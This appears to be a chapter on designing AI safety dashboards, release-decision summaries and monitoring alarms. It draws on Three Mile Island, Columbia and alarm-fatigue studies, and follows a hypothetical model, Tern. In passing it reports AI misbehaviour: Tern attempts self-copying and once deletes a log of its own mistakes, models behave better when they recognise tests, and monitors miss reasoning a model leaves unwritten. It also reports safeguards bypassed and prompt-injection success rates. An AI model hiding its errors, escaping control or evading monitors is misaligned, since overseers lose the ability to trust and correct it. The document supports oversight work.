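A display can follow every rule about colour and still mislead people if it measures the wrong thing. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close, and reactor coolant escaped through it. The President's Commission on the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators relied on the light, believed the valve was shut and did not heed other indications.

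According to BTW Media, those indications included unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation and falling coolant pressure. The leak continued for about two hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a second valve.

The light was a safety improvement. According to the President's Commission, the plant had installed it after the valve stuck open a year before the accident. That history may have made the operators more willing to trust it. The commission also blamed deficient training, so a better light alone might not have prevented the accident.

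The engineers' association IChemE lists the missing valve position indicator among the root causes of the Three Mile Island accident and considers a "command to close" signal an inadequate substitute. The plan in the NRC's *Task II.D* called for design changes to provide a positive indication of valve position. Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* suggests a switch on the valve itself, with an alarm whenever the valve's position conflicts with the command.

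An AI dashboard can easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the head of product switches off Tern's browsing tool, and the dashboard changes to "Browsing: off". If the dashboard takes that line from the settings, it shows only that the command was given, and some servers may still be running the old settings. A count of the web pages Tern opened in the past five minutes would show whether browsing had stopped. The safest design displays both the setting and the count, and warns the team when they conflict.

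A line such as "Suspicious sessions: 0" has a similar weakness, because the count will also be zero if the monitor has crashed. The team can check that the monitor is working by regularly sending it a harmless test case that it ought to flag, and displaying when the monitor last flagged one.

### Late, missing and untrusted data

Each line on a dashboard should show what the system measures, when it took the reading and what the reading leaves out. The time matters because a number from this morning can look exactly like one from a minute ago. Hill and colleagues note that Fermilab's existing plots often show new readings on top of old ones, with little to distinguish their ages.

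Some control rooms show doubtful data in a distinct colour. In Fermilab's new palette, magenta means that a reading is erroneous. Argonne National Laboratory's *MEDM Color Standards* gives operators a rule of thumb that they should not believe a value in white text. An operator who moved between the two laboratories would have to relearn the code, because Fermilab uses white for borders and empty space. Adding the words "late", "no data" or "failed check" avoids this problem.

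When data stop arriving, a chart should show a gap for the missing period. If the software draws a line across the gap, readers see a smooth trend through hours that nobody measured. The dashboard also shouldn't present the last value as current, show zero instead, or keep displaying a reassuring colour.

### A hospital's monitor for its AI tools

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has designed a dashboard to monitor the AI tools used across its hospital system, because their performance can deteriorate after deployment. This job is close to that of an AI developer's monitoring team. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe how they developed the dashboard in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*.

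They first held nine design sessions in which clinicians, leaders and technical experts helped create early prototypes. After building a working version, they interviewed eight more people and revised it. Specialists from several fields then looked for usability problems by checking the design against general principles instead of watching people use it, a method called heuristic evaluation.

The resulting system has performance dashboards, a page for each model, and "accordion" summaries that expand when a user wants more detail, as in a layered report. Salwei and colleagues found it hard to support teams spread across the health system, who must track problems and respond to them together. The platform is now open-source. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* lists UCSF and Mass General Brigham among the health systems in a developing network around the platform.

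Design sessions and interviews are a good way to find out what users need and what confuses them, but they can't show whether staff notice a failing model sooner. To test that, Vanderbilt would need something like the ASM study, with simulated faults and a comparison group, and preferably with random assignment.

### Current values and their history

People who monitor a system need to know both the latest value and whether it has been rising. In *The Now and Then*, Purdue, Bertini and Tory (2026) tested ways to show both together. Participants recruited online imagined monitoring a factory and saw 16 small line charts at once, one for each machine.

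In the first experiment, with 49 people in the analysis, finding the machine with the highest current output took about 10 seconds on ordinary charts. People were 28% faster when the latest point on each line had a marker that grew with its value. With the marker in a corner of the chart instead, they were still 23% faster at this task than with ordinary charts, but 19% slower at finding machines whose output was increasing. The marker on the line did not significantly slow them at that second task. When people only had to look up one particular machine, none of the designs differed significantly from the ordinary chart.

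The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, added an acceptable range of output. Some charts showed the range as a grey band. Others coloured the points outside it, orange for too high and blue for too low, and left normal points grey. With the band, people took about 16 seconds to find the machines that were currently out of range. They were 11% faster than this with coloured points, and 32% faster with coloured points plus the growing marker. Colour also reduced mistakes about past performance. With the band, people more often chose the machine with the longest single period out of range, overlooking one that had spent more time out of range in total.

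These results support using strong colour for abnormal values, and the orange and blue avoid the problem with red and green. But the participants searched still images for a few seconds at a time, so the findings are more relevant to a team watching many customers or models than to a board studying one chart. Markers that grow with the value help most when high values are bad. On a chart of blocked attacks, the weakest safeguard would get the smallest marker, so plotting successful attacks would be better.

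### One dashboard page, line by line

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint on clinical AI, recommends writing a monitoring plan before deployment. The plan should include baseline performance, data feeds, alert thresholds, how often someone reviews the results, who is responsible and when to withdraw the system. Most of these can appear on the dashboard.

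Suppose that Tern's developer has released it to 12 vetted security firms. Its monitoring team watches for signs that someone is using Tern against networks they have no permission to test. At 14:05, the page looks like this:

| Line | Text on the page |
|---|---|
| 1. Title | Tern, vetted security firms: sessions flagged as possible attacks on networks they may not test |
| 2. Data | Complete to 14:00 for 11 of 12 firms. NO DATA from firm 7 since 09:20; access ends at 15:20 unless data return |
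| 3. Current value | 6 sessions from 13:00 to 14:00, without firm 7. Usual range with all firms: 5 to 9. Limit: 10 |
| 4. History | Hourly counts for 14 days, with a line at 10, a larger marker on the latest count and hollow points for incomplete hours |
| 5. Safeguard | Network filter switched on at 08:00. Last blocked a test attack at 14:02 |
| 6. Not covered | Images. In the last trial, the monitor caught 81 of 100 planted attacks |
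| 7. Response | At 10 or more, the duty officer suspends the accounts involved within 30 minutes. If two firms are involved, the head of safeguards withdraws network access from all 12 |

The state of the data comes before the current value because it changes how the team should read that value. Firm 7 usually accounts for about three flagged sessions an hour. The hourly count was 9 before the firm's data stopped and is now 6. On a dashboard that treated missing data as zero, the drop would look like an improvement. If firm 7 is behaving as usual, the true count is still about 9, one short of the limit.

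Only the second line currently has a coloured background, and it is also marked with stripes and capital letters. If the count reaches 10, the third line turns red and the words "over limit" appear beside it. Everything else stays black and grey. Line 5 shows both the command and evidence that the filter is working, unlike the light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the command.

Line 2 sets a separate deadline for missing data: the company suspends a firm's access after six hours without any. The most likely cause is a broken connection, but someone who had taken over the firm's account would have a good reason to cut off the data first.

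## Writing the summary that the decision rests on

Once the drafters of a release report have chosen and ranked the findings, they have to fit them into a few sentences for the chief executive, and each cut can change what a finding means.

### How a finding changes as it gets shorter

A tester records that Tern had "0 successes in 12 tasks" in copying itself to another server. In the next draft this becomes "we found no evidence that Tern can copy itself", then "Tern can't copy itself", and finally, in the summary, "Tern is safe". The tester's version shows how much testing the team did. The "no evidence" version would be just as true if nobody had run the test. "Tern can't copy itself" goes beyond what 12 tasks can show, and "safe" covers harms the test didn't measure. Drafters can prevent most of this by keeping the number of tasks in the sentence.

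Qualifiers also drop out when a finding passes from one organisation to another. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. In the part of its assessment that Anthropic printed in the system card, METR called the evaluation preliminary and judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that its tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Below the quotation, Anthropic wrote that it interpreted this as consistent with its own determination. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote that the model is "well below" its human engineers and that METR's testing was consistent with this, but did not mention that METR had been unable to find the model's limits.

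Developers can also extend a result from one version of a model to another. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected partners and releases the same underlying model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. In its launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. But when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it. Fable 5's users therefore get a mixture of the two models' behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledged in the body of the card. Treating the two versions as equivalent probably does little harm for alignment, since Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same. It would be badly wrong for hacking, where Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, far behind Mythos 5. The executive summary does explain that difference.

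Shortening can also exaggerate danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* finds that many results from tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, led to headlines that ignored the tests' limitations.

### The Columbia slide

The best-known case of a badly placed caveat comes from the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessed the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

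One of the engineers' slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggested that their computer model exaggerated damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Further down, in smaller type, a note said that foam could get through a tile's coating if it was heavy and fast enough. The decisive caveat, that the flight conditions were "significantly outside" the test data, came at the very bottom. The foam that hit the wing had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch piece in the test, so the tests could hardly support the title.

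The slide used "significant" and "significantly" five times, for things as different as an error in the computer model and damage that could destroy the shuttle. According to *NYT Magazine* (2003), the official investigators concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, welcomed their criticism and argued that serious analysis needs better tools than slides.

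The engineers could have put the caveat in the title: "Our tests can't show whether the wing is safe, because the foam was 640 times larger than anything we tested." It is much less clear that this would have saved the crew. Spaceflight Now reports that, before any analysis had started, shuttle managers shared their belief that the strike posed no safety issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report found that the engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after they had cut it to fit the schedule. At the mission managers' meeting, it got three minutes. Recordings show the meeting's leader rushing to the conclusion that there was "no safety-of-flight" issue.

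The slide was also about tiles, but the foam had made a hole in a panel of a different material on the front edge of the wing. Some engineers wanted to photograph the wing in orbit, which NASA never did. A clearer slide could have strengthened their case, though it could not have revealed the hole itself. The slide seems to have made it easier for managers to keep a belief they already held.

NASA managers had also softened their language for foam damage before the flight. They used to class each loss of foam from that part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly". The Board reports that when a large piece came off in October 2002, they classed it as an "action" item, which was a lower status. The Board also found that NASA had similarly downgraded the faulty joint before the Challenger disaster.

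### "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the report

Even a one-word summary can be wrong. When Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A first round of corrections on 11 June fixed spellings and some figures that named the wrong model, but did not change the risk level. On 25 June, Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in the summary to match the body. For 16 days, someone quoting the summary and someone quoting the body would have reported different risk levels as the card's main conclusion on alignment.

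The mistake made the models look riskier, so wishful thinking probably didn't cause it. It could still have misled people, because anyone who remembered the first version of the June summary would have missed the increase to "low" in August.

The corrected summary still lacks the second half of the assessment, that the risk is higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Drafters can avoid both problems by writing the risk level and its qualifier as one sentence and copying it in full wherever the level appears. Someone who didn't write the summary should then compare each claim in it with the section it came from.

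### Conclusions that go further than the tests

Some developers put bad news in the summary. In the summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and admitted that its own judgement on the model's help with novel biological weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. In the summary for Opus 4.8, it reported that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against attacks such as prompt injection. Many companies would have left these findings in the body. Putting them in the summary shows readers early which parts of the report to examine.

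The reassurance that follows such an admission needs as much checking as the admission itself. For Opus 4.8, the next sentence is that safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. The results in the body support this for only one of three kinds of use:

| Use, with extended thinking and safeguards on | Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | Scenarios with at least one successful attack in 10 attempts | 12.4% | 3.9% |
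| Writing code | Single attempts that succeeded | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Test cases with at least one successful attack in 200 attempts | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

Lower scores are better on every row. Opus 4.8 did better on the browsing test, though this comparison favours it because the attackers had developed their methods against Opus 4.7. On the coding test, Anthropic acknowledged a slight regression but argued that the new model's safeguards strike a better balance between stopping attacks and interrupting harmless work. On the computer use test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 1 of 14 cases against Opus 4.7 and 7 of 14 against Opus 4.8. The gap of six cases was the same with safeguards. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but nothing in this test suggests that the gap closed. A more accurate summary would be "safeguards close the gap for browsing,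 but not for coding or computer use".

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (June 2025), which questioned OpenAI's "on the cusp" wording, found similar gaps between results and conclusions in other companies' reports. Google DeepMind, for example, concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, but it gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic ruled out catastrophic hacking ability in Claude Opus 4. For one set of tests on three simulated networks, it reported only that the model generally did better than a predecessor that had already beaten two of the networks.

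A conclusion can be true even if the report doesn't support it. Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests on which Meta's model did poorly. When other researchers repeated them with a better set-up, the model's success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta had reached the right conclusion with a bad argument. Decision-makers can't rely on that argument, because it would also have led them to approve a dangerous model.

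One commenter defended the companies, arguing that current tests reflect real work so poorly that a model can score very well and still be of little use to an attacker, which would justify very high thresholds. This may be right, but the argument belongs in the companies' reports, where experts could challenge it. None of the companies appears to have answered the post directly, but Stein-Perlman reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that four of them had changed their position by August 2025. They now accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and based their case for safety on safeguards instead. This replaced a weakly supported claim with one that needs evidence that the safeguards hold.

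Outside criticism of the Opus 4.8 card concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning miss whatever it doesn't write down. Other Claude models did much of the grading, and models from one family may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. These criticisms show that some of the card's conclusions are firmer than its methods allow, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

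Anthropic had already disclosed much of this. It mentioned in the summary that the model showed some awareness of being tested and tended to reason about how its work would be graded, and it judged the effects on behaviour to be modest. It had also asked Mythos Preview to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no test specifically targeted training-gaming, in which a model tries to satisfy its training process instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal, and published the review. The list of key findings omits this caveat and still includes the claim that the tendency "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior".

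Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends that policymakers ask what exactly someone is claiming, what the testers measured and whether the two match. Drafters can ask the same questions about each sentence of their summary.

### Telling an executive how confident to be

A claim in the summary needs a separate statement of confidence, just as a risk level does. In Barrett and colleagues' example of a weather forecast, "sunny tomorrow" is the claim, and a record of being right 19 times out of 20 is a reason for 95% confidence in it.

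Confidence falls quickly when an argument has several steps that all have to hold. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety argument about hacking, with seven components. If the components are independent, being 95% confident in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

0.993⁷ = 0.95

With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole is only about 70%:

0.95⁷ = 0.70

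A drafter who writes "we are highly confident in each part of the argument" may therefore be describing an argument with a three in ten chance of failing. But adding any uncertain step lowers the overall confidence figure, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one that skips steps. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such figures are more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute measures of confidence. On a decision page, naming the weakest step is probably more helpful than printing the overall figure.

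One proposal for executives is a diagram that rates four things separately: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the confidence as a number. In the example diagram the number is low, which is expected to prompt questions. Agreement counts as high only if it comes from parties with different incentives, so approval from five colleagues at the same company would not qualify. The proposal also includes defining the terms of the claim, for example by stating which loss, at what probability, makes a risk "unacceptable".

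They did not test the diagram on executives. Three good ratings might distract readers from a bad one, so it seems sensible to add a short phrase beside each rating, such as "evidence: 20 attempts in one simulated network".

### The parts of a decision page

Suppose Tern's product team sends the chief executive this summary:

"We ran 40 tests on Tern and found no evidence that it can copy itself. It failed 85% of its attempts to break into a company network. Four experts assessed the remaining risk of such break-ins, which is medium. With its safeguards on, Tern is safe to release."

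Everything before the last sentence is true. But failing 85% of attempts means Tern broke in 3 times out of 20, and the team had agreed beforehand that a single full break-in would limit the release to vetted security firms. The risk is medium only under that limit and high if anyone can use the model, so the product team has applied the rating for one release to a different one. It has also left out that outside testers got around the safeguards in 6 hours.

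The rewritten page starts with the decision, so that the reader knows what the evidence is for:

| Part | Text for Tern |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Approve a release to 12 vetted security firms once we have met the conditions below. No public release |
| Claim | Under that limit, there is about a 1 in 300 chance that a user breaks into company networks and causes over $10 million in damage within a year (medium risk). Our confidence is low |
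| Strongest evidence for | Limiting access cuts the estimated risk from 1 in 50. On a separate risk, Tern failed all 12 self-copying tasks |
| Strongest evidence against | Tern broke fully into a simulated network in 3 of 20 attempts. Testers got around its safeguards in 6 hours. It scored 61% on virus questions (limit 55%) and once deleted a log of its own mistakes |
| Not tested | Spoken conversation, and attackers who make more than 200 attempts. Tern appears to recognise 22% of alignment tests, so we don't count those results in its favour |
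| Dissent | One of the four experts puts the risk at 1 in 80, which is high: "A stolen account gives a criminal everything the firm has. I would wait." |
| Conditions | The repaired safeguards withstand 40 hours of attack. Outside biologists finish their tests and support the release. Browsing is off and the medical filter is on |
| What would reverse the decision | A firm loses control of its account, or someone finds another general way around the safeguards. We then suspend all access and decide again |

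The summary puts the untested areas and the dissent before the conditions so that a reader can check whether the conditions deal with them. The conditions on this page only partly do, because none of them protects against a stolen account, which is the dissenting expert's main worry. The chief executive could ask for stronger login checks or decide that suspending access after a theft is enough.

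The dissenter should write the dissent line, since a drafter who disagrees with an objection will tend to state it weakly. If nobody objects, the page should name the people the drafters asked, because an empty dissent line may only mean that nobody felt able to speak. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that in organisations with a strong safety culture, leaders generally respond to unanimous agreement by arguing the other side.

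The page is several times as long as the product team's summary, but an executive can still read it in two minutes. If it has to be shorter, the drafters should shorten the evidence for and against by the same amount, because cutting only the caveats would turn it back into the first version.

### Who should write and sign it

The product team may have written its summary in good faith. People tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports the conclusion they want, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. A team that has worked on Tern for a year may sincerely regard 17 failed break-ins as the important part of the result.

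NASA's safety staff should have questioned such reasoning. But the Board found that they depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, and that those who helped assess the foam strike were mostly silent. The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would verify whether each shuttle was ready to launch and would have the sole power to waive technical standards. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget.

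An AI company can't copy this completely, because everyone on its staff has some interest in its success. But it can at least assign the summary to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date. An outsider would be more independent but know less about the tests, and so could more easily miss an omission.

Anthropic's use of an AI reviewer suggests a partial solution to this problem. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal discussions, which outside reviewers seldom see, so it could notice concerns missing from the draft. However, its independence is doubtful because it comes from the same developer as the model under review. It also initially found its own review of the previous card and produced a very similar one, until Anthropic told it to avoid earlier reviews.

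Barrett and colleagues describe a "sentencing statement", which an evaluator signs after examining a safety argument. The evaluator states that they understand the system and the decision, have actively looked for doubts, considered their own biases, and identified what evidence could disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues cite no evidence that signing such a statement improves anyone's judgement, and signing could easily become a formality. The item on disproof is the hardest to sign without thinking, because the evaluator has to write something specific.

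For Tern, each tester could sign only the sentence about their own result, the writer could sign for the page as a whole, and the chief executive could sign the decision. The page would list each signer's role and any financial interest in the release beside their name. Staufer and colleagues found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. A tester who thinks the sentence misrepresents their result would refuse to sign it, and if the writer won't change the wording, the tester's objection would go in the dissent line.

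## Keeping monitoring alarms few enough to be acted on

After the chief executive signs the decision page, a monitoring team starts watching how people use the model. Every alarm takes someone's time, and harmful use is so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless sessions. If there are too many alarms, the team can't read them all and may develop alarm fatigue.

### Why most alarms are false

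Suppose that Tern's developer later releases the model to the public, and that 20 of its two million sessions a day are truly harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. Many readers would conclude from these two figures that an alarm is probably real. But the monitor raises 18 real alarms a day and about 2,000 false ones:

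0.9 × 20 = 18

0.001 × 1,999,980 ≈ 2,000

The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are real, is therefore under 1%:

18 / (18 + 2,000) = 0.9%

The same calculation works for any monitor. If b is the base rate (here, the share of all sessions that are harmful), d is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and f is its false positive rate, then:

PPV = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

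For Tern, b is 1 in 100,000 and f is 1 in 1,000, so false alarms outnumber real ones by more than a hundred to one. Catching more harmful sessions would hardly change this, since a monitor that caught all 20 would still have a PPV of only 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the team would have to cut the false positive rate to about 9 in a million. Getty, Swets and colleagues had already noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV.

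The base rate also explains why a monitor can look excellent in testing. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless sessions, Tern's monitor would raise 900 real alarms and 1 false one, for a PPV of 99.9%. Developers often report PPV as "precision", but readers can't tell what it means for real use unless the report also gives the mix of harmful and harmless sessions in the test.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their filters against jailbreaks raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Across two million sessions a day, the same increase would mean 7,600 extra refusals daily, most of them presumably of harmless requests. Those filters block requests automatically, so a false positive leaves a user without an answer. If a monitor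 sends cases to people instead, the developer's staff have to spend time reviewing each false positive.

### What a second check saves and loses

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing 2,018 alarms a day takes 168 hours, so seven people would have to be working at all times. The developer could instead add a second check, such as a slower model that reads the whole session before anyone sees the alarm. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. The table also shows what a third check with the same rates would do.

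| Checks | Alarms a day | Real alarms | PPV | Review time a day | Harmful sessions missed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 2,018 | 18 | 0.9% | 168 hours | 2 |
| With a second check | 116 | 16.2 | 14% | 9.7 hours | 3.8 |
| With a third check | 20 | 14.6 | 74% | 1.6 hours | 5.4 |

OpenAI's automated investigators play a similar part in the monitoring of its training runs.

The second check saves about 158 hours of review a day but misses 1.8 harmful sessions. Without it, the developer would spend roughly 88 hours of review to catch each of those extra sessions. That is probably too much if the harm is spam but worthwhile if the harm is help with a biological weapon. The decision therefore shouldn't be left to whoever tunes the software, and a developer may want different checks for different harms.

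These figures assume that the monitor and the second check make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. The monitor's false alarms are harmless sessions that look harmful, such as a novelist planning a fictional bank robbery, and the second check may flag them too. If it kept half of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 1,016 alarms would remain and would take 85 hours to review. Dependence can also help, because the harmful sessions that the monitor catches are probably the most obvious ones, so the second check might keep more than 90% of them.

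The team can avoid the assumption by measuring the second check only on sessions that the monitor has already flagged. One day provides 2,000 false alarms to measure it on. Real alarms are rarer, so the team would need to collect them for several weeks or plant some of its own. A third check needs to be measured the same way, and its row in the table is the least reliable because it assumes that all three checks fail independently.

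### What too many alarms do to people

In the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery on 24 July 1994, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, which arrived faster than anyone could read them. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier. HSE's investigation found that a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no open outlet. The screens gave no overview that would have made this easy to see, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of finding the closed valve, but the display would still have shown it as open.

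Alarm fatigue builds up more slowly, and much of the research on it comes from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days, about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false.

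The paper calls 88.8% the "false positive rate", but it is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless cases that the monitors flagged. It corresponds to a PPV of about 11%. A reader who compared the 88.8% with the 0.1% for Tern's monitor would wrongly conclude that the hospital's monitors were hundreds of times worse.

Many of the real alarms needed no action either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were real. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode, accounted for 334 of these. Under treatment guidelines, an episode of less than 30 seconds doesn't warrant drugs to control the rhythm. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. An AI monitor can have the same problem if it correctly flags breaches too minor for anyone to act on, so a team should count the alarms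 that led to action as well as those that were real.

Drew and colleagues measured the alarms but not how nurses responded to them. *Alarm system management* (Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce, 2015) reviewed the evidence on responses. The factor most often associated with how people respond was informativeness, roughly the share of alarms that correctly warn staff of a specific hazard. The literature did not support the total number of alarms as a direct cause of poor responses. Informativeness ranged from 1% to 20% across healthcare. Tern's monitor alone would be near the bottom of that range, and the second check would raise its informativeness to 14%, still within the range.

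Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to fewer alarms when more of them are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to about half of the alarms when half were true. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none.

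Matching wastes much of the information in an alarm. A person who responds to 75% of alarms without being able to tell which are true will miss a quarter of the true ones. A reviewer who matched their response rate to the reliability of Tern's first monitor would open about 18 of its 2,018 alarms a day and find a real one about once every six days. This extrapolates far beyond the reliabilities that Bliss and colleagues tested, and reviewers whose whole job is to open alarms would surely open more. They could still match less visibly, by opening every alarm but reading most of them carelessly.

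False alarms can also make people less likely to trust that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when no alarm sounds. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a gauge for faults. Each student had no alarm, a perfect alarm, an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or an alarm that missed 32 of 40 faults.

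Students given false alarms were worse at telling faults from normal readings than students with no alarm at all. They still acted on 93% of the true alarms, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones. They followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials where no alarm sounded. They seem to have been checking the gauge themselves, although their alarm never missed a fault. Missed faults affected only how students behaved when the alarm was silent. With about eight students in each group, the experiment was too small to measure these effects precisely, but it is a reason not to treat extra false alarms as harmless when they come with catching more real cases.

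### Fewer alarms did not always help

Reducing the number of alarms may not be enough to reduce alarm fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) describe changing the default settings on the heart monitors in a 20-bed intensive care unit and retraining the nurses. Alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. Of the unit's 39 nurses, 24 completed a survey of attitudes before and after. The researchers had decided that a change on any question would be meaningful if at least eight nurses reported it, and no question reached that number.

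Several things could explain this. The nurses still had 59 alarms per patient per day, and the rate of blood pressure alarms, which made up more than half of those, had fallen by only about 11%. The unit had also moved to a new building with unfamiliar monitors two and a half months before the change. Sowan and colleagues did not check how many of the remaining alarms were real, so the nurses may have been right to trust them no more than before. The survey also measured attitudes, and the nurses could have responded to alarms better without feeling any different about them.

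The result fits Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce's emphasis on informativeness. Cutting alarms helps when it removes false alarms and keeps most of the true ones. If Tern's team discarded half of its 2,018 alarms at random, reviewers would have half as much to read, but the PPV would still be 0.9% and nine more harmful sessions a day would go unnoticed.

The wider evidence is thin. *A State of Alarm* (Stallard) summarises a 2022 review that found few experiments linking changes in the number of alarms to results for nurses or patients. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) adds that researchers have not established how strongly alarm load affects fatigue and don't agree on how to measure fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) found 13 relevant studies from the past decade and included them regardless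 of quality. Many of the results are nurses' own accounts. In one study, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

Driving simulator studies have also had mixed results, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026). Some found that drivers responded less to warnings when more of them were false, and others found little difference. In the paper's own experiment, drivers ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings.

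*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports on observations of nurses before and after their unit introduced a manual on managing alarms. Effective responses, in which a nurse checked the alarm and dealt with its cause, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Clear instructions may therefore help, though more than half of the responses were still ineffective.

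Unlike nurses, people reviewing AI sessions read text at a desk, and an alarm stays in the queue until someone opens it. Boredom may be a bigger danger for them than noise. A reviewer who opened 12 of the first monitor's alarms an hour for eight hours would have about a 42% chance of finding no real case. After the second check, about one alarm in seven would be real. Nobody has shown that this rate is enough to keep reviewers careful, so the developer should measure their performance directly.

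### How many alarms one person can handle

Process plants have numerical targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. These typical figures come from an article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, which the control system maker Emerson also distributes:

| Measure for one operator | Target | Take action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
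| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. Under IChemE guidance, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to another article in Chemical Engineering, operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if they are simple alarms.

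Average alarm rates can mislead without flood measures, because a flood of alarms can still fit within a daily target. The 275 alarms before the Milford Haven explosion would have been within the target of 288 a day if no others had sounded that day.

The targets are also less well established than they look. Chemical Engineering calls for more research on operators' performance to validate them, and ISA acknowledges that not everyone agrees with the numbers, which can depend on the process and on how complicated the response is. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that much of EEMUA's guide is generic enough to use in other sectors "with appropriate interpretation". For AI monitoring, that interpretation has to account for how long a review takes.

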